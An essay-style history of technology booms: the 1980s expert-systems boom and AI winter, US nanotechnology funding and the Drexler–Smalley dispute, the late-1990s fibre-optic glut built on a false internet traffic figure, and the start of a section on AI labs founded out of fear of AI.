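An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. It stores its knowledge as if-then rules, separate from the code that applies them. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist, writes down rules, tests them on sample cases, traces each mistake to the rule that caused it and goes back to the specialist. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built an expert system called Mycin for diagnosing blood infections. The group then removed the medical rules and kept the rest as a "shell", to which other people could add rules from their own fields. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

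XCON, an expert system, worked out which parts each customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer required. It started with 480 rules, and the company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than 40 million dollars a year. DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that investment in the field was about a billion dollars in 1985. Start-ups such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and the Carnegie Group sold advice and shells, which were software for building expert systems. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research.

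The research conferences changed too. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its first in 1980, and eight of the papers had "expert" in their titles. By 1984 the meeting felt like a trade show, and anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job. One veteran of those years remembered that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week. Software Memories' *AI memories*, whose writer dealt with many of the vendors, says the business never grew very large but drew undue attention.

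Some insiders warned that the boom could collapse. At the 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work, Japan gives up, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this was unlikely. He said some people were calling this scenario the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

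### The collapse

Lisp machines were the first market to decline, starting in 1987. Lisp machine makers sold to a small number of laboratories, while Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to all kinds of engineers and could spread development costs over far more customers. Ordinary processors improved with Moore's law and soon ran Lisp well enough that few buyers would pay extra for a special machine.

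The software companies had a different problem. Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers on cases near or beyond the edge of their rules. They also could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever products or regulations changed. By 1989 Digital needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, which was affordable for a company saving 40 million dollars a year. DuPont's systems were reportedly saving about 10 million between them, or around 100,000 dollars each, which would not pay for many specialists. Most firms had no problem as costly as Digital's, and the boom had raised specialists' wages beyond what they could afford.

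Senator adds that the start-ups were selling the wrong thing, because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, and the shells they sold contained none. Customers also needed their systems to work with the databases their businesses ran on, which the early products did poorly. Database software came out of research laboratories at about the same time and became standard in companies because nearly all of them had a use for it.

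DARPA's own attempt to build a general expert system ran into difficulty. The original goal was software that could handle 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second, and the agency paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to work towards it. Teknowledge delivered its product late and did not connect the parts as planned. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, wanted programs in C, the language of ordinary business software, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend money on translating the product from Lisp. In a 1987 article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran Teknowledge's research, described the goal as 10,000 rules or more. His 1992 revision of the article gave no target speed.

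In late 1987 DARPA put its computing research under Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University who had already written that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming and not to any general principle of intelligence. He summoned contractors individually to a hotel dining hall, where each had fifteen minutes to justify their funding from the far end of the room. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp learned that their current contracts would be their last. Schwartz did not cause the two companies' troubles, but without him DARPA might have been more patient with them. DARPA also abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Its leaders later moved the computing money to high-performance computing, mainly fast numerical calculation, and let the name Strategic Computing lapse.

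Britain's Alvey programme ended more quietly. Georghiou and his fellow evaluators judged that it had largely met its technical aims and built a strong research community. But the government had limited it to research well short of marketable products, few firms were able or willing to exploit the results, and GEC and Plessey, the leading participants, kept losing ground to competitors. A committee asked for a far larger successor (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*), but the government reduced the funding from 1988.

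The Fifth Generation lasted longest and came closest to its written targets. ICOT's final machines had about 1,000 processors in total. Kahaner's summary implies that each processor made roughly 200,000 inferences a second, or 200 million together if all ran at full speed, which is within the target range set in 1981. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the technical results, including the large gains in speed from using many processors at once (Bibel 1992, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*).

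In June 1992 the New York Times, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and produced nothing that Japan's computer industry wanted. MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Much of it ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, so the ministry paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary computers. Fuchi remarked that critics had called him reckless ten years earlier and now complained that he had not achieved such grand goals. The project had committed in 1981 to a design that would take ten years, and the market for special hardware disappeared before the project finished.

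McDermott's worst case was about half right. DARPA's vehicle drove itself along roads in demonstrations, but the agency cancelled the project long before it could manage the planned 50 kilometres of open country. The start-ups mostly failed or shrank, though Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived into the 2000s. Japan continued with a successor programme, Real World Computing. Researchers did rename their projects. By 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and much of the work continued under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

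### What lasted

Speech recognition was the clearest technical success of Strategic Computing. DARPA had stopped funding it in 1976 for lack of progress, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found soon afterwards that speech sounds were easier to analyse than previously thought. The 1983 plan set a target of 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and working systems reached it by the end of the programme. They used statistics to estimate which sounds a recording most probably contained, then used the frequency of word sequences to choose between words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write" after "turn". The key findings came before the programme, so its funding probably sped up this success rather than causing it.

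Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vehicles, which DARPA had funded alongside the abandoned vehicle project, became a foundation for later projects. Database companies built if-then rules into their products, though few users would have thought of them as AI. An Alvey demonstration project on mobile information systems was a step towards the cellular network that Racal Electronics launched in 1985 as Vodafone.

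The programmes also trained people. The New York Times credited the Fifth Generation with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. One programmer at IntelliCorp said that his years on a DARPA contract had given him the equivalent of a doctorate. Universities kept teaching AI through the slump, and in 1991 the main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten areas that every computer science student should cover.

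For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British specialists and studied the earlier booms. Galanos objects to the phrase "AI winter" because it implies that AI is one technology, when it is a bundle of them, some of which kept improving while others lost their funding. The phrase also suggests that the next collapse will arrive like a season. Funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily during the slump, so it was not worldwide.

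Students in the boom years learned little about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. The leading textbooks taught rules and logic instead, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Researchers returned to neural networks during the 1980s, usually without calling the work AI, and Roland and Shiman write that it influenced Strategic Computing. The systems behind the present boom descend from that work.

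## Nanotechnology: promises and warnings that arrived together

Robert Cooper persuaded Congress to support Strategic Computing by playing up a threat from Japan. Advocates of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, faced a more awkward threat, which came from their own technology. The engineer Eric Drexler described both its benefits and its danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). For the next twenty years, people seeking money for the field had to decide how much of his book to use and how much to disown.

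### Assemblers and grey goo

Atoms are less than a nanometre across, while a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. In a 1959 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that the principles of physics did not rule out moving matter atom by atom. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that engineers could do this by designing protein molecules to act as simple machines, using those to build better machines, and eventually making materials to exact atomic specifications.

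In the book he called the resulting machine an assembler. It would hold reactive molecules in place and join them in a programmed order, so it could make almost anything that chemistry permits. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* retells one example, a "meat machine" about the size of a microwave oven. The owner shovels in grass clippings or old bicycle tyres and takes out fresh beef two hours later.

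An assembler handles only a few atoms at a time, so one working alone would take far too long to build something as large as a steak. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to copy themselves first. He imagined one that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy. The two then build two more, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are about 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days, though they would run out of raw material long before outweighing the Earth.

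The self-replication that would let assemblers make beef cheaply would also make an accident fatal. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that nanotechnology enthusiasts nicknamed "grey goo". Anyone who feared grey goo had already accepted the hardest part of the promise, that assemblers could be built. Drexler did not ask anyone to stop developing the technology, which he expected to arrive whatever any one country did. He wanted careful developers to get there first, and he co-founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare.

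### How nanotechnology won its budget

In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee that control over individual molecules could become the basis of cleaner and more efficient manufacturing. Al Gore, who chaired the session, was enthusiastic, but no large programme followed for years. Many scientists were scornful, and one critic called the movement a "nanoreligion".

*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history, gives most of the credit for the money to a more conventional figure. Mihail Roco was a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. He wanted to rid the subject of exaggerated claims, and he had plenty of arguments that did not depend on assemblers. The scanning tunnelling microscope let researchers see single atoms, and in 1990 two of them used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. In 1991 MITI, the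 ministry behind the Fifth Generation project, pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology. American budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering were stagnant. Chip makers worried that Moore's law was running out and wanted research on what would come next. One participant considered the chip makers' lobbying a critical factor.

In 1997 Roco helped organise a workshop that put federal spending on nanotechnology at $115 million a year and compared it with programmes in Japan and Europe. A fellow organiser later recalled that some scientists were uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided beforehand that the United States was behind. In March 1999 he presented President Clinton's advisers with a plan to spend about $500 million a year.

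The extravagant claims returned once the campaign needed politicians' support. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, had already told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler. In June 1999 Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a spherical molecule of 60 carbon atoms, told Congress about "a golden new era" and his own experience of cancer. When Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) on 21 January 2000, he asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel and a device the size of a sugar cube that held the contents of the Library of Congress. That autumn Congress approved $465 million, 72 per cent more than the year before.

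Drexler's influence on this is disputed. His own Foresight Institute maintains that his vision helped to launch the NNI. An article in The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to him, claimed that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not in stain-resistant trousers, one of the few products on sale. The reasons on record are more mundane. Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research centres in states such as Mississippi, and Smalley told senators that a vote for nanotechnology was a vote for basic science. Drexler's vision probably supplied the sales pitch, but some version of the programme would probably have come without him, given the new microscopes, the Japanese money and the chip makers' worries.

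### Old research under a new name

The official American definition of nanotechnology covers work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, where materials can behave in unusual ways. This is far broader than Drexler's idea. Open Philanthropy points out that it includes carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, neither of which can be programmed to build large objects. A chemist who had spent years making 20-nanometre catalyst particles could apply under a better-funded heading without changing the experiments. By about 2004, when the smallest features on microprocessors shrank below 100 nanometres, ordinary chips also met the size criterion.

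*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry and partly aligned it. Some scientists found the label as limiting as it was useful. "Membrane technology" had also joined separate trades under one promise, but membrane researchers then had to solve the problems that promise committed them to. By contrast, much of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's money went to people who could already do what they proposed, and nobody had to build a molecular assembler. Companies also borrowed the word. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* lists "nano" car polish, ski wax and a $420 face cream.

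Relabelling makes the budget figures hard to interpret, because the growth included both new work and old work that agencies had begun to count as nanotechnology, and the totals do not separate the two. It also makes the forecasts easier to meet. Science managers had predicted a trillion-dollar market by 2015, which is an easy target if the full value of every product with a nanoscale component counts.

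### Joy's warning and Smalley's attack

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published the most famous warning about nanotechnology, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy writes that *Engines of Creation* had calmed him in the 1980s by suggesting that abundance was on its way. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work. But in the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed by how much of its long section on dangers he had forgotten.

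Joy began to worry after a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with machines. Joy came to think that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and he called for limits on research into the most dangerous technologies. But he also predicted that molecular electronics would become "enormously lucrative" within the decade and draw large investments into all of nanotechnology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight.

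The NNI's supporters saw the essay as a threat to their funding. At a Senate hearing that May, Christopher Bond, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NSF funding, mentioned the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified food. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley attacked Drexler's ideas because he feared that Joy's warning would cost the field government money. The institute is hardly a neutral source, but Smalley's own words suggest that he was worried about public fear.

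Smalley also made a scientific case in Scientific American in 2001. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom around a reaction site to control the reaction, and that its arms, themselves made of atoms, would not fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would cling to the arms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do, and pointed to living cells as proof that this kind of machinery can exist.

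Drexler and Smalley published their exchange in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley argued that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to water-based chemistry could not make steel or silicon. Drexler said his designs were dry and mechanical. Smalley objected that such designs gave up the chemistry that makes enzymes work, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. He ended by saying that Drexler and the people around him "have scared our children", and that there would be no self-replicating robots of the kind Drexler dreamed of.

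The argument ended without an experiment to settle it. Nobody has built an assembler, but few funders have paid anyone to try. Congress ordered a study of molecular self-assembly in its 2003 nanotechnology act, and in 2006 the National Research Council's committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately Drexler's kind of manufacturing would work.

By then the field had moved on without Drexler. In *what happened to nanotechnology*, Miller recalls that the organisers of a 2003 conference on the subject's implications wanted Drexler to speak, but their academic funders kept him off the programme. In 2004 Drexler accused the NNI's leaders of abandoning the original vision because public concern about its dangers might interfere with research funding. Then in June, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported, he published a paper arguing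 that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, though he still held that runaway replicators were possible in theory.

### Whether the warnings brought in the money

Federal spending on nanotechnology grew more than eightfold between 1997 and 2004, while warnings about it became more prominent. Talk of catastrophe may have attracted money by convincing people that the technology was powerful, or people may have started to worry because so much money was going into it. The table shows the budget for four fiscal years and the warnings the public had heard by each one.

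| Fiscal year | Federal budget | Growth per year since previous row | Main warnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million | – | Drexler's book |
| 2000 | about $270 million | 33% | Drexler's book |
| 2001 | $465 million | 72% | Joy's essay |
| 2004 | $961 million | 27% | Calls for a moratorium; studies of toxic particles |

The biggest jump in funding came right after Joy's essay, but Roco had asked for about $500 million one year before the essay, and Clinton had announced the increase ten weeks before it. Congress then approved slightly less than the administration wanted. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's concerns influenced the congressional debate in either direction. Funding also grew a little more slowly after 2001 than before 2000, when few people outside the field had heard of grey goo, though both growth rates are uncertain because some existing research was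 relabelled as nanotechnology.

Most of the later warnings came after the new funding. The ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium once the NNI was under way. Toxicologists began to speak publicly about newly designed particles, and insurers, still paying asbestos claims, began to estimate what lawsuits might cost. McCray suggests that the funding contributed to these anxieties. Joy's essay fits this pattern less well, because he was alarmed by news from a laboratory rather than by the funding.

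To show that warnings sped up nanotechnology, we would need evidence that an official or investor cited the danger as a reason to fund it. The closest statement on record came from Clinton's outside science advisers, who said in November 1999 that the leading country would have a great economic and military advantage for decades. That statement was about power, and it came before Joy wrote. The warnings may even have slowed Drexler's own programme, if he was right that the NNI's leaders avoided it for fear of public alarm.

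Warnings may still lend a doubtful technology some credibility. Audétat recalls that scholars of nanotechnology worried about this after 2001, when governments were paying for studies of the ethics of machines that might never exist. Funding such a study makes the machine look more likely. The historian Lee Vinsel later coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads a technology's inflated claims. Warnings plausibly made nanotechnology more credible, but nobody has shown that this affected research funding.

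### What the warnings achieved

The British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2003, after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, treated self-replicating robots as a distraction. The panel was more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which people might inhale and which can be more reactive than the same substance in bulk. It advised regulators to treat such particles as new chemicals and industry to avoid releasing them until more was known, but it rejected a moratorium. Fewer than 30 per cent of people in its survey had heard of nanotechnology, so promoters' fears of a public panic were mostly unfounded.

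The panel also asked for a dedicated centre to study the risks, at £5–6 million a year for ten years. The government declined to set one up but paid for several public dialogues. According to McCray, Joy's essay encouraged US policymakers to fund research on risks. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* put spending on environmental, health and safety research at nearly $650 million since 2005, out of almost $18 billion for the whole programme since 2001. Physics Today reported a larger share, 11 per cent, going to "health and the environment" in 2004, but that phrase may also cover medical uses.

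Regulation was light. British and American agencies first asked firms to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, and few did. The United States made reporting compulsory only in 2017. The European Union went further with cosmetics, and since 2013 has required manufacturers to mark nanomaterial ingredients "(nano)" on the label.

### Pessimism and attention

Nanotechnology's promoters mostly made optimistic predictions, while AI's promoters have succeeded with dark ones. Audétat attributes this difference to competition for attention. Until the mid-1990s, he argues, governments justified research almost entirely by economic growth. When that argument became less persuasive, promoters made grander promises, such as curing cancer or ending ageing. These eventually became too optimistic to believe, and "disruption" seemed both more exciting and more credible. When nanotechnology lost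 its appeal around 2010, investors were glad to move to AI.

His main example is a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. The figure got wide coverage, while a Pew Research Center survey the next year, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, got almost none. Governments and think tanks then produced some 200 reports on the future of work, and many countries felt pressure to adopt an AI strategy.

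This explains well which stories spread, but it explains investment less well. Nanotechnology's funding rose fastest while its official story was optimistic. Audétat dates the end of the gloomiest AI coverage to March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, yet investment in AI kept growing. As he acknowledges, AI also had the advantage that people were already using it on their phones. Pessimism may have been credible because the technology worked. Whether warnings from people who later founded AI companies had a stronger effect is a separate question, since those people were raising money themselves.

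Nanotechnology has produced important things, but mostly not the ones described in Drexler's book. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones gives the example of the tiny particles that carry messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines, which imitate cell biology and don't draw on the idea of assemblers. He adds that Silicon Valley's evangelists now expect AGI, rather than nanotechnology, to solve everything.

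The President's budget request for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) was a record $2.2 billion for 2025, according to the initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*, and fell to $1.45 billion for 2026. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) defends the smaller sum by listing the fields that depend on nanoscale research, starting with artificial intelligence.

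## The fibre-optic boom and a false growth rate, 1996–2002

The forecast behind the fibre-optic boom was exact and easy to check, unlike the forecast of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market, which was so loosely defined that almost any outcome could have met it. In the late 1990s telephone companies, bankers and officials told each other that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and more than a dozen companies built expensive networks to carry it.

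An optical fibre is a thread of glass that carries data as pulses of light. In the mid-1990s a fibre on the busiest American routes carried 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) a second. From 1996 carriers could buy equipment that sent many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data. By 2002 a single fibre could carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second each, 320 times as much as before.

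### From UUNET to the government

The 100-day figure was roughly accurate in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the general public online and traffic grew roughly tenfold a year. It came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic between cities. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of September 2002, Dreazen found the first formal mention of the figure in a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi. The paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, who also said that demand would far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future. A trade association study described in Laser Focus World traces the figure to a WorldCom press release of February 1997.

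In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated the figure. The introduction states the 100-day doubling as fact. Page 8 credits it to UUNET, with an endnote that cites only the Inktomi paper. AP then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, also repeated the figure. An investor could easily have counted two agencies and several analysts as separate confirmations, but Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies.

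UUNET's growth figure probably described its network's capacity rather than its traffic. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom later conceded that the figure had referred to capacity, though it denied misleading anyone. O'Dell's statements from 2000 fit this account. In May he said that UUNET's capacity, which he measured by multiplying each link's speed by its length, was doubling every four months. Late that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. Coluccio (2010), on a network engineers' mailing list, asked what had happened to the traffic in the speed-times-length measure.

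Another member of the list, Yu (2010), recalled that the original statement described UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume an intent to deceive. That may well be right about 1997, but it is harder to excuse UUNET's chief operating officer, who told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

### What the measurements showed

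Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, had been estimating traffic from figures that networks agreed to show him. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put traffic growth at about 100 per cent a year. The table compares estimates of monthly traffic on the main American internet links with the traffic each growth rate implies, starting from the end of 1996.

| End of year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If doubling every year | If doubling every 100 days |
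|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. A carrier that planned on 100-day doubling would have expected about 1,500 times too much traffic by the end of 2000.

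Anyone could have found the error using public data. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko took the last well-measured figure, 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, and doubled it every three months for six years, which gave about 240 million terabytes a month. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that came to 1.5 million bits a second per user, day and night. Most users had modems that managed 28,000 bits a second at best, and were online for less than an hour a day.

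The evidence for yearly doubling was weaker than the evidence against 100-day doubling. Most providers kept their statistics private, so Odlyzko often had to rely on circumstantial evidence, and the consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year. Tripling gives an 81-fold increase over four years, about 300 times less than 100-day doubling would give. Odlyzko also proposed that yearly doubling was a natural rate, a new form of Moore's law, but that rate did not last. RHK put American traffic growth at 85 per cent in 2002, and *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long decline in the rate despite huge potential sources of demand.

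### Why the correction did not spread

Until the government broke up its monopoly in 1984, AT&T published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve expansion. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* explains that AT&T's successors treated such figures as trade secrets, so no carrier knew how fast the whole network was growing. The publicly funded internet backbone, which had been well measured, closed in 1995.

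Many engineers nevertheless knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list what they had believed during the boom. According to his summary of the replies, newcomers at small providers tended to take the claim seriously because their own traffic was exploding. One had seen it grow a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at large networks could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET, and by the late 1990s they were sure the claim was false. This is roughly the pattern MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. The veterans did not say so in public, some out of loyalty to a small profession. The managers of one provider, Genuity, feared that if they gave a lower rate, people would conclude that the company was losing market share.

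The false rate was also useful inside companies, since managers who seemed to be in such a fast-growing market did not have to defend every expansion plan. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He convinced them that the true rate was about twofold. Their own traffic was growing fourfold, so their market share was doubling every year, when they had thought it was shrinking by more than half. Many of them seemed disappointed, because the story of a shrinking share had helped them get money from head office.

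### How the number became fibre

Carriers used the growth rate to argue that there was no risk of building too much fibre. When James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, discussed his third-quarter 2000 results with financial analysts, he cited the doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. A shortage would have meant high prices and good profits for carriers.

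Each carrier then planned for a share of the same imagined traffic. If twenty companies each make the seemingly cautious assumption that they will win a tenth of a market, together they will build for twice its size, even if they have all forecast that size correctly. In American local telephone service, the market shares that new entrants projected added up to 20 times actual demand, according to *Irrational Exuberance* in strategy+business. Many companies there and elsewhere also argued in their business plans that a "mere 1 percent" of all telecom spending would be enough to repay investors, without considering who else was counting on the same spending.

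Equipment makers lent many of these carriers the money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing. Start-ups wanted to spend as little of their own cash as possible, so manufacturers competed on loan terms as well as on features. Credit departments were supposed to check whether customers could repay, but in a boom they usually gave way to sales staff who wanted to close the deal. A manufacturer could report a sale immediately, although the loan would be repaid only if the customer got the traffic it expected. Growing sales looked like evidence of demand, even though manufacturers were lending customers part of the money.

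Spending by others also seemed to confirm the forecast. ClickZ, a trade publication, describes how internet start-ups were encouraged by the fibre being laid, and the fibre companies by claims about the internet. These claims included the traffic figure and an equally false one that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity. According to Lightwave, new carriers attracted new makers of optical systems, which in turn attracted component suppliers. O'Dell was still giving talks in 2000, with one slide reading "If you aren't scared, you don't understand", and predicting that traffic would grow at least a millionfold in five years.

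### The crash

Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, puts physical investment in the American telecom boom at about $150 billion, or 1.5 per cent of GDP, and judges that about $100 billion of it was wasted on long-distance fibre. Hecht reports that a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 counted $250 billion of dubious loans for laying fibre. The $150 billion total covers investment and the $250 billion total covers loans, and neither is precise.

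By September 2002, carriers were using only 2.7 per cent of the fibre installed in the United States, according to the research firm TeleGeography. At the end of that year, it estimated that 10 per cent of fibres carried any traffic and that 10 per cent of the channels on those fibres were lit, so carriers were using about 1 per cent of what the cables could have carried. These figures overstate the waste. Digging the trench and buying the right of way cost far more than the glass, so it made sense for carriers to lay spare fibre and add the expensive electronics later. But RHK estimated that traffic filled only 5 to 15 per cent of even the fully equipped internet capacity. Odlyzko estimated in Laser Focus World that American internet traffic averaged about 300 gigabits a second, less than half of what one fibre could carry with the best equipment.

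Prices for capacity fell by an average of 65 per cent a year for two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with 12 billion dollars of debt. WorldCom filed in July, after an accounting fraud of some 11 billion dollars. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. XO Communications, 360networks and most other long-distance data carriers also failed. Level 3 lost more than 95 per cent of its stock market value but survived, helped by 500 million dollars from a group led by Warren Buffett.

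Global Crossing's original plan assumed that traffic would double every year, which was about right. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But rivals obtained them, encouraged by the false claim that traffic was growing much faster, and built too much capacity. The glut contributed to Global Crossing's failure even though the company had not believed the claim. Its expensive expansion on land also contributed.

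The false growth rate changed how much carriers built, but seems to have had little effect on traffic. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew at a steady 88 per cent a year from 1996 to early 2001. The network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, when it was badly congested, and Odlyzko found only a brief extra spurt of growth. The forecast of scarcity was self-defeating, because companies that expected a fibre shortage laid so much fibre that one could not occur.

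The boom would probably have happened without the false figure. Governments had opened telephone markets to competition, new optical equipment had made capacity far cheaper, and investors had money to lend. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the episode makes sense only in the context of those technical and regulatory changes. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, compared blaming the statistic to blaming the starter's pistol for the deaths of sprinters. That comparison slightly understates UUNET's responsibility. Even yearly doubling, which was far faster than the 10 per cent growth of telephone calls, would have justified a lot of new fibre, but with that figure it would have been much harder to tell investors that no amount could be too much.

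### Technology, forecast and returns

People who cite the fibre boom as a warning or a comfort often confuse three questions: whether the technology mattered, whether the forecast was right and whether investors got their money back. The internet mattered as much as its promoters had said, but the traffic forecast was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and most investors in long-distance networks lost heavily. Global Crossing's shareholders lost their money even though the company's traffic forecast was sound. In contrast, Odlyzko calls the dot-com companies a roaring success for society despite some ludicrous forecasts, because Yahoo's value alone exceeded the losses on all the failures.

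Infrastructure that loses money for its investors can still benefit society if others use it. The Australian site Caslon cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 American companies sold more than 30 billion dollars of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for about 4 billion. Those buyers could offer cheap connections because the first owners had absorbed most of the cost. It is less clear how much of the fibre was ever used. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that carriers never lit much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre soon became available. Some carriers pulled the new fibre through empty ducts left over from the boom, so the ducts may have been the most durable part of the investment.

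### Fibre and data centres

Technology companies are now building data centres for AI under several of the same conditions as the fibre boom. Companies plan for shares of a market whose size they infer partly from one another's spending. Some suppliers help finance their customers, and most figures on actual use are private. The growing number of chips, like UUNET's figure, measures capacity rather than how much work customers want done or what they will pay for it.

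An unused duct or fibre can wait years for traffic at little cost, and its owner can put off buying the electronics. In an AI data centre, the chips are a large part of the cost and the owner buys them at the start, so idle chips lose value as better ones come out. Fibre capacity could lose value too. Odlyzko pointed out that carriers sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts although, with traffic doubling yearly, a customer would need almost ten times as much within three years. He thought buyers should write off the whole cost over about that period. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections would be the closest equivalent of the empty ducts, and the chips would be much less useful to later owners.

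Another possible difference is that carriers left most of their fibre unused from the day they buried it, while data-centre owners install chips to run them at once. If the chips stay busy, data centres will have no counterpart to the 2.7 per cent figure, though owners could still lose money if customers paid too little to cover the cost before the chips became obsolete. A shortage now would not rule out a later glut, because network capacity was also scarce in 1997, only four years before the fibre glut was plain.

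## Fear of AI and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Three of the leading AI laboratories, DeepMind (London, 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021), all had founders who thought that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Their expectations about AI, including this fear, led them to start the laboratories. Some of the people who spent years warning about the danger now think they sped up the technology they feared.

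### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

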